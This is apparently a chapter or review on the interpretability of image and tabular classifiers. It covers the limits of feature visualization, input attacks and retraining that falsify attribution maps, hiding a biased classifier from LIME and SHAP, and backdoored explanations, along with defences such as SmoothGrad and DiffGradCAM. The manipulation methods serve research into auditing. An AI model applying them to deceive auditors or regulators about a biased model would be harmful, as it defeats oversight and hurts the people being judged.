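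Feature visualizations can be ambiguous even for a weighted sum of two pixels. Both $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). Their visualizations are identical, but for the image (1, 0) the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Of the function types that Geirhos and colleagues studied, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input can always be fully predicted from their visualizations. If the observer knows that a function changes slowly enough between images, they can at least tell whether a new activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

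The theorem shows that a misleading $f'$ exists, not that training is likely to produce one. It covers trained networks, but the proof chooses the training data to suit $f'$ and spreads the inputs evenly over all possible images, whereas real training data consists of photographs. The theorem also requires good predictions for every possible image, including static, although a user might care only about realistic ones. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training leads to misleading units. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show whether visualizations are useful for the networks people train.

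### Do visualizations help people predict a unit's response?

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether visualizations show people what causes a unit to respond. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit, and a fifth saw none. Each group had 50 online participants, and two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions.

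| Reference images | Online participants correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Visualizations helped, but no more than photographs did, although the task was meant to test the supposed advantage of visualizations. Even without references, always choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the picture would have been right 63% of the time. In an earlier study by the same group, people judged which of two photographs activated a unit more, and photographs were better references than visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues replicated that result online.

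The patches were 90 pixels wide, so one patch may hide both an eye and much of the face around it. The task could therefore miss some of the precise information in a visualization. Results also varied greatly between units, with many close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues later looked for a reason for this variation, using data on 84 units from another study. People tended to understand a unit better if the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a visualization (a correlation of −0.36), which would fit the idea that simpler functions are easier to interpret. But how far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relation to how well people understood the unit (0.02).

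### Using a visualization as a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does. In one such exploration by Olah and colleagues, a unit's visualization contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better guess. The photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

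The penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, but it can also reveal that a unit has several unrelated triggers. One unit responded to the faces of cats and foxes and also to cars, which a single picture might not have shown.

Researchers still present visualizations together with photographs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows both for features of recent vision models, along with people's descriptions of each feature. It includes features that people named confidently but inaccurately, so even an interpretation that seems obvious needs testing. For the dog unit, one could paste patches of fur into photographs without dogs and measure the activation. The unit should respond strongly if it detects fur, but not if it detects the tops of dogs' heads.

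## Can someone make an explanation misleading on purpose?

Researchers have deliberately made a feather detector display a doughnut and a rifle detector display a penguin. Attribution maps, feature rankings and counterfactuals can also be deliberately manipulated. Someone can alter an input, such as a medical scan, to change its explanation without changing the prediction. Someone who controls the model can falsify the explanations for all its inputs.

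### Changing the picture and keeping the label

A doctor might use a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. With such cases in mind, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the usual adversarial attack around. Instead of a small change $\delta$ that alters the prediction, they looked for one that alters the attribution map $I$ as much as possible:

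$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

They tried several versions of $D$, the measure of how much the map has changed. One lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the importance in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, a network correctly recognised a trailer truck, and the attack moved the focus of the map to a cloud above it.

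The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. It covered plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. The predicted label never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed. After random noise of the same size was added, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. Optimised changes altered the explanations far more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

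The figure for noise exaggerates how much the maps changed. A photograph of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are only 2% of them, and small changes in ranking can replace many of that 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The attack on the centre of mass produced the most noticeable shifts.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most. For a classifier that distinguished roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training photographs remained in the top five after the attack. In one case, the most influential photographs for a sunflower changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

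Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. If $h$ is the explanation method, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants and $g$ the network's output, their search alters the image $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the heat map more like the target, and the second keeps the model's output close to the original. In one demonstration, the heat map of an altered photograph spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

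Dombrowski and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until its explanation map matched the other's. They did this 100 times for each of six explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backwards to the pixels. The network assigned every altered photograph to the same class as before, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, as measured by squared error, correlation and an index of structural similarity. Tests on three other network designs gave comparable results.

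In both studies the attacker has to be able to edit the input and compute gradients through the network, which normally requires its weights.

### Why the map can turn while the score stays still

Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and outputs the larger value as its score, $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At the input (1, 0.99), the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient map gives all the credit to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1), leaves the score at 1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map gives all the credit to the second pixel.

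Networks contain many such bends because their most common component, the ReLU, returns the larger of zero and its input. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), an ordinary attack on the prediction pushes an image across a decision boundary, whereas an attack on the map moves the image along the boundary's contour, keeping it on the same side.

In the two-pixel example, the input has to start near the bend. A photograph can start much further away because tiny changes to many values add up. Suppose the score is the larger of two units' values. Each unit is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The units' values are 5 and 3, so the score is 5 and the gradient consists of the first unit's weights. If the signs of the two sets of weights are unrelated, they are opposite at about half of the photograph's values.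 Shifting one of those values by a single brightness step, 1/255, in the right direction lowers the first unit by 0.01/255 and raises the second by the same amount. After 51,000 such shifts, the units' values are 3 and 5. The score is still 5 and the photograph looks the same, but the gradient now consists of the second unit's weights, so the new map may have nothing in common with the old one.

This fits a finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to change than those of ImageNet photographs, which have more pixels.

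Dombrowski and colleagues turned the geometric idea into a theorem about plain gradients. The inputs that receive a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. The more sharply the surface curves, the faster the gradient can turn as an input moves along it. They consider a smoothed network, in which a number $\beta$ sets how sharp the bends are, and write $n(p)$ for the gradient at $p$ after scaling it to length 1. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, they prove that

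$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the distance along the surface. This distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical pictures may still be far apart along the surface.

A smooth version of the two-pixel score is $\frac1\beta\log(e^{\beta x_1}+e^{\beta x_2})$, which approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Its curvature where the two pixels are equal is $\beta/\sqrt2$. With $\beta=1$, moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for the maximum itself. One family of defences smooths the network for this reason. The theorem covers only gradients, although the attacks also worked on other methods, such as LRP.

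Ghorbani and colleagues maintain that the explanation methods are not broken. A gradient map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one particular input, both before and after the attack, and the map changes because that sensitivity has changed. The viewer's mistake is to assume that two pictures that look the same and get the same label must get it for the same reasons.

### Attacks since 2025

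Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) argue in *EXIAA* that such attacks have attracted too little attention because they have demanding requirements, such as access to the model's weights and many steps of optimisation. Their own attack takes one step and needs only the model's predictions, its explanations and a collection of other pictures. It finds the class that the model ranks second for a photograph, chooses a picture from the collection that the model confidently assigns to that class, and blends a faint copy of that picture's most important pixel values into the photograph.

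They measured how much the map changed as a percentage of the original map's total, so the change can exceed 100% if the map is completely rearranged. For comparison, they added random noise to the photographs. The table shows the results when the blend affected 10% of the values and the second picture had a weight of 6%.

| Network | Explanation method | Change in map, attack | Change in map, noise |
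|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient map | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| Vision transformer | Gradient map | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Vision transformer | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% |

The model's confidence changed by about 2 percentage points on average in each row. On the vision transformer, the attack changed the maps clearly more than noise did. On the ResNet-18 it changed them only a little more, and with weaker settings the noise sometimes changed them more. The attack also altered the photographs slightly more than the noise did, which may account for part of its lead. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' attacker, someone using this method can't choose what the new map will show.

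Explanations of vision-language models can also be manipulated. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, divides an image into patches, and a common way to explain its output is to show how well each patch matches the caption. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) alter a photograph so that these patch scores shift towards a different caption while the overall prediction stays the same. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the map of patch scores shifted towards the ground and the wall.

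They tested three versions of CLIP on three collections of photographs. In all nine combinations, the reported change in probability was 0.004 or less. To measure how much the maps changed, they divided the number of patches that ranked highest both before and after by the number that ranked highest at either time. The last column converts this ratio into the share of top patches that remained among the top patches.

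| Photographs | Overlap ratio | Top patches that stayed at the top |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate the maps arbitrarily. These numbers support a weaker claim, since most of the top patches stayed where they were even on ImageNet. One of their checks also raises doubts about the mechanism. When they removed the part of the objective that should move the map, the maps shifted more than under the full attack (overlap ratio of 0.72, compared with 0.79).

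They describe the attack as needing no access to the model's parameters, but each step uses a gradient computed through the model. That is a minor obstacle for CLIP because anyone can download it. Some of the effect also carried over between versions. Photographs altered for one version had overlap ratios of 0.59 and 0.63 on the other two, while those altered for the largest version transferred less well, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.86. An attacker might therefore develop altered photographs on a public model and use them against a hidden one.

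### Training a network to show false maps

An attack on an input has to start again with every picture. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead. They imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. A regulator will check the model's accuracy on test data and look at attribution maps to see whether it is fair. Rather than remove the bias, the developer trains the model a little further to minimise

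$$\text{classification error}+\lambda\cdot(\text{distance between the model's maps and the desired maps}).$$

The developer needs control of the weights and some training data, but doesn't change the inputs the regulator will use. Heo and colleagues modified a network trained on a standard income dataset. Its accuracy stayed essentially the same, but its LRP explanations no longer gave race and sex high importance.

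Heo and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks so that Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps, would highlight the border of a photograph regardless of its content. The success rates below come from 10,000 validation photographs and depend on a threshold they chose.

| Network | Maps moved to the frame | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
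| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

They also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" would highlight the fire engine in the same picture and the map for "fire engine" would highlight the elephant. This worked for about 95% of the test pictures on VGG19 with LRP, and for 76% to 88% on ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM. It almost always failed on DenseNet-121.

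Heo and colleagues used a version of the deletion test to check whether the extra training had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps accurate. Damaging pixels in the order given by the original network's maps affected the original and manipulated networks almost equally, so both still relied on much the same pixels. Damaging pixels in the order given by the new maps did less harm than damaging them in a random order. The new maps were therefore false, and an auditor who ran this test on the submitted network would have reason to suspect them.

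Adding small random changes to the weights did not help either, as both the accuracy and the false maps stayed largely intact. A robust classifier could also be manipulated. Maps averaged over many noisy copies of a picture were much harder to falsify.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) updated the attack in *DiffGradCAM*. They trained four ImageNet networks for one more pass through the data, which took about five hours per network on one graphics card. The training pushed the area highlighted by Grad-CAM towards the border of the picture, but kept it about as large as in maps from some ordinary networks so that its size would not look suspicious.

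They also identify a weakness in any map based on a single class score. A network's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a classifier has two classes with the scores $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=0$. Adding $10x_2$ to both gives

$$y_1=x_1+10x_2,\qquad y_2=10x_2.$$

The difference between the scores is still $x_1$, so every probability stays the same and the second pixel has no effect on any decision. But the gradient of $y_1$ is now (1, 10), so a map of that score shows the second pixel as ten times more important than the first. Simonyan and colleagues had good reason to explain raw scores instead of probabilities, but this lets a dishonest developer alter the map by adding any term they like to every score.

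### A theorem about behaviour away from the data

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. A manipulator has much more freedom if the model only needs to behave normally on realistic inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that, under technical conditions, one can extend a function defined only on the data manifold to the whole input space, with any slope in the directions perpendicular to the manifold.

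If $x_2$ is zero in all realistic inputs, then $f(x)=x_1$ and $f(x)=x_1+100x_2$ give the same results on those inputs, so no test on realistic data can tell them apart. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100), and the second makes $x_2$ look like almost the only input that matters. For photographs, the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values, so the data leave most directions of the gradient undetermined.

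The manipulator can't change the slope along the manifold, since that would alter the model's behaviour on realistic inputs. In the example, the first entry of the gradient is 1 in both cases. The manipulator can make the other entry large enough to obscure it, but a method that measures the slope only along the manifold can still recover the accurate information. The theorem also concerns functions in general, so experiments like those of Heo and colleagues are needed to show whether ordinary training can produce a particular false map in a particular network.

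### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP

The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model are often unrealistic. A person's record might combine a long criminal history with an age at which nobody could have acquired one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that recognises such inputs and treats them differently:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

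Here $f$ is a biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people normally get their decision from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly test $\psi$. Geirhos and colleagues' doughnut network exploits the same difference between real inputs and the inputs an explanation method uses.

Slack and colleagues made the bias as extreme as possible by letting $f$ use only one feature, race or gender. The harmless classifier used a decoy, either an invented feature unrelated to race or, for the credit data, the size of the loan instalments relative to income. They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the version built to deceive SHAP made the same decisions as the biased classifier.

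| Data | Feature behind every decision | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to deceive LIME always made the same decisions as the biased classifier. For one defendant, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's weight went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to deceive. With two decoys instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. Up to a quarter of the decisions in the SHAP version also differed from the ones the manipulator wanted.

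To carry out this attack, a developer must control the deployed model, have a sample of realistic data and know which method the auditor will use, because classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. The attack also needs an accurate detector of unrealistic inputs. Against LIME, it worked well once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt to prevent the attack.

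Mask searches are probably vulnerable in the same way. A photograph with a grey or blurred hole is easy to recognise, so a model could use a harmless classifier on such pictures.

### Steering a counterfactual search

In 2021 Slack and other researchers applied the idea to counterfactual explanations. They trained models whose counterfactual searches give very different results after a slight shift in the input. This can happen because a search that follows the gradient may end in different places depending on which side of a dip in the score it starts.

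Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with the feature value $u$ the score

$$s(u)=\begin{cases}-1+0.1\,(0.05-u) & \text{if } u<0.05,\\ -1+(u-0.05) & \text{if } u\ge 0.05,\end{cases}$$

and approves the loan at zero. From $u=0$ the score rises to the left, so the search walks left and reaches approval only after a change of 9.95. From $u=0.1$ it rises to the right, and a change of 0.95 is enough. A lender could tell favoured customers to adjust their applications by 0.1 first. An auditor who ran the search on the original records would find that the two groups faced equally steep requirements.

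The manipulator needs to train the model and arrange the small shift for the people meant to benefit. The weak point is the claim that the search found the nearest approval. From $u=0$, a change of 1.05 to the right would also have led to approval, and an auditor who repeated the search from several starting points would probably find that change.

### Explanations with a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) extended backdoors from predictions to explanations. In the simplest version, the trigger makes the heat map show a picture of the attacker's choice without changing the prediction. In a "red herring" attack, the trigger also changes the prediction, and the map draws attention to something irrelevant. In the most deceptive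 version, the trigger changes the prediction but the map looks the same as it would without the attack.

The experiments used a small network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a square that covered 1.6% of the picture. In the red herring attack, the trigger made the network label 99.6% to 100% of the pictures "automobile", and the explanation map showed a square, a meaningless pattern or the reverse of the normal explanation. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.0%. One network could also have four triggers, each with its own false map.

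The disguise worked better for some explanation methods than for others. Grad-CAM maps of ordinary pictures stayed close to those of the original network, but plain gradient maps changed considerably. Someone with the original network could notice this by comparing the maps, which an auditor who has only the finished model could not do.

Noppel and colleagues describe a practical use against a detector of malicious Android apps. An attacker who has fooled the detector into calling a malicious app harmless would want a red herring, an explanation that highlights harmless features, because an unchanged explanation would point to the app's malicious parts.

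The attacker must control training or be able to replace the finished model, and must later place the trigger on an input. An outsider usually can't do this, but many organisations outsource training, and a supplier would have the opportunity.

### Audits that rely on explanations

Pesce and colleagues' point about access matters most for attacks on inputs. A patient or a loan applicant rarely has the weights of the model used to assess them. They would have to rely on a public model, on alterations that transfer from a similar one, or on a weaker attack that needs only queries. The point is much weaker when the manipulator is the developer, who has the weights, the training data and plenty of time, while the auditor often has only the finished model.

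Few developers would train a model to look more biased than it is, so an explanation that reveals a bias can be useful evidence even if the developer is dishonest. But if the developer had a reason to hide a bias, an explanation that shows none is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Heo and colleagues' regulator, who sees only the manipulated network and its maps, could not know that the maps had once highlighted race.

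Using several explanation methods makes deception harder, especially if the developer doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose. Classifiers built to manipulate LIME's explanations failed against SHAP, and networks trained to falsify Grad-CAM's explanations often had little effect on LRP's. But disagreement between methods doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

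Anyone who knew the defendants' race could have found the racial bias in the classifiers of Slack and colleagues without an explanation, by comparing outcomes between racial groups. The versions built to deceive LIME based their decisions about real people on race alone. In the version built to deceive SHAP, the harmless classifier made some of the real decisions, but 91% of the decisions about defendants still matched those of the biased classifier, so the difference between the groups would have remained large. The comparison requires real records that include the sensitive feature, and lenders and courts may not be willing or allowed to share them. It also can't show whether a model uses race itself or something correlated with it, such as an address, which auditors often use explanations to find out. It would miss a backdoor unless some of the records contained the trigger.

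## Which defences keep attribution maps stable and faithful?

An attribution method can be stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar maps, without being faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would withstand any attack on the input, because changing the picture could not change the map. But it would be worthless, since it would produce the same map for a classifier that relies on the centre, one that relies on the corners and one that guesses at random.

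A faithful map can also be unstable. In the earlier example, the score is the larger of two pixel values. Shifting the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) moved all the credit from the first pixel to the second, and the gradient map was accurate both times. A more stable map would have to credit a pixel that has no effect on the score at that exact input. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual notion of stability largely leaves out how much the model's output differs between the two inputs. A poor stability result may therefore reflect a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method.

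### Averaging over noisy copies

The best-known way to steady a gradient map is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*. It adds random noise to the picture $n$ times, computes a map $M_c$ for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_i).$$

In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the first pixel larger in about 53% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.99). The averaged map is therefore about (0.53, 0.47) at that input and about (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1), so the credit shifts slightly between the two inputs instead of jumping from one pixel to the other.

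Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range and found little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 times as long to compute as a plain gradient. They compared maps for 200 random photographs by eye and judged the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They could not rule out that the speckle in the raw maps was accurate, because a network may depend on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, still describes this as uncertain.

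Averaging maps over noisy copies also protects poorly against an optimised attack on a large picture. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, invisible shifts changed the gap between two units' values from 2 to −2, which replaced the first unit's map with the second's. Random noise of 10% typically changes that gap by only about 0.55, because most of its contributions cancel. Nearly every noisy copy of the original would therefore give the first unit's map, and nearly every noisy copy of the altered picture would give the second's. Averaging removes the effect of bends close to the input, but an attacker can reach bends further away.

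### Smoothing the bends themselves

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a cheaper defence that follows from their theorem about curvature. To compute the explanation, they replace every ReLU in the network with a softplus,

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which has no sharp bend. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −0.005 to 0.005. With $\beta = 1$, the softplus's slope goes from 0.499 to 0.501. The original network still makes the predictions, and the softplus version serves only for the explanation. A value of $\beta$ around 1 worked well.

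For a single-layer network, the softplus version provably gives the same gradient as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution, whose width is inversely proportional to $\beta$. In deeper networks, the two methods' maps only look similar. The softplus version needs a single forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy.

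Dombrowski and colleagues also tested both methods against an attacker who knows about them. They ran 100 attacks on each kind of map, altering the photograph to make the smoothed map match a chosen target. The resulting maps resembled the targets much less than they did without smoothing, even though the photographs were altered as much or more. The two defences were about equally robust.

Lowering $\beta$ further makes the map more stable, but eventually removes all its information about the input. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each neuron's slope approaches a fixed number that doesn't depend on the input. If the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, its gradient becomes the same for every picture, so its map is as constant as the one that always highlights the centre. The robustness tests can't show where between these extremes the map stops describing the original network.

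### Combining maps and comparing scores

Another defence averages the maps of several methods. If an attacker changes one of three maps and leaves the other two alone, the average changes by only a third as much. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) found that attacks on Guided Backprop transferred poorly to LRP. A follow-up, *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), reports that on ImageNet the average was more robust than any single method, even when the attacker knew the network's weights and which methods were averaged.

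Averaging requires computing one map per method, which takes little compute for gradient methods. But an average of unfaithful maps may not be faithful. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all failed the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, and averaging their maps would not correct any error they share.

DiffGradCAM, the defence of Piland and colleagues, addresses a developer who retrains a network to falsify its Grad-CAM maps. One way to do this is to add the same misleading term to every class score. DiffGradCAM therefore explains the difference between the score of class $c$ and the average score of the other classes,

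$$\Delta^c = y^c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}y^j,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Any term common to all the scores cancels. In the earlier two-class example, this changes the gradient from (1, 10) to (1, 0), which matches what the classifier does.

DiffGradCAM takes about 50 milliseconds per map, the same as Grad-CAM. Piland and colleagues report that it reproduces Grad-CAM's maps on unmanipulated networks and resists their manipulation much better. However, they used the same retrained networks to test every method, so they didn't test DiffGradCAM against a developer who trains a network specifically to defeat it. Such a developer could change only one class score by adding a term that is zero for all realistic inputs, and that term wouldn't cancel.

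### Training the network to resist attacks

The defences so far leave the weights alone, but a developer who controls training can also change the network. Adversarial training, the standard way to produce a robust classifier, looks for the worst small change to each training picture and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

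$L$ is the classification error, and no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This objective has no term for attribution maps, but it strongly affects them.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared three versions of a network on three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). One version had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus a filter that blurs the grids of activations after the first block of layers. The network adds a learned mixture of the blurred grids to the originals, which preserves fine detail.

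They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each gradient map was. The index is 0 if all pixels get equal credit and close to 1 if a few pixels get nearly all of it. They also measured relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output between two inputs that get the same label. Lower values are better. The map figures are averages over 1,000 test pictures that all three versions classified correctly.

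| Data | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
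| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. But it worsened relative output stability on all three datasets, meaning the maps changed more for a given change in output. Blurring the activations recovered more than half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. No blurred network quite matched ordinary training. Other filters gave mixed results. A simple local average did better than ordinary training on ImageNette (2.52), but slightly worse than no filter on CIFAR-10 (2.59).

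Part of this trade-off may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the change in output. If that change falls from 1 to 0.5 while the map's change falls from 2 to 1.5, the ratio rises from 2 to 3, although the map has become steadier in absolute terms. This resembles the problem Kiourti and colleagues raise, because the result again depends on the network as well as the attribution method.

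The faithfulness scores, where higher is better, changed little on Fashion-MNIST and mostly rose on the other two collections. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, for example, the score was 0.20 with ordinary training, 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with blurring. These scores come from ROAD, the removal test reported to favour blurry maps.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced it.

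| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, with blur | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These ratings measure plausibility, which can mislead. The students trusted the ordinary networks least, even though those networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on both collections.

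None of these experiments tested an attack on the maps. The noise was random, and the attacks used in training targeted only the label. Label attacks also still succeeded on most ImageNette pictures after adversarial training, which raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%. Heo and colleagues provide better evidence about attacks on maps. Their retraining falsified the maps of a robust classifier too, although it required control of the model's weights.

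### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves a weighted sum of the pixel values by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, as Goodfellow and colleagues argue. Training against that change therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. In a network, the entries of the gradient take the place of the weights, so adversarial training should favour networks in which the absolute values of those entries have a small sum.

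A penalty on the sum of absolute values tends to set small entries to exactly zero. Suppose two pixels carry the same information, but the first has twice the contrast, and the classifier is accurate whenever $2w_1+w_2=1$. A penalty on the squared weights is lowest at (0.4, 0.2), where both pixels get credit. A penalty on the absolute weights is lowest at (0.5, 0), where they sum to 0.5 instead of 0.6, so the second pixel gets no credit.

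Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem about neural networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while $\varepsilon$ and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier $f$ that has the lowest possible error and, among all such classifiers, minimises

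$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$. The second measures the complexity of the function, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to $\varepsilon$. For a weighted sum, the expression reduces to $\lVert w\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2$. The second term is smaller when the same total weight is spread over several pixels, but in the two-pixel example (0.5, 0) is still the best solution for every $\alpha$ up to 1.

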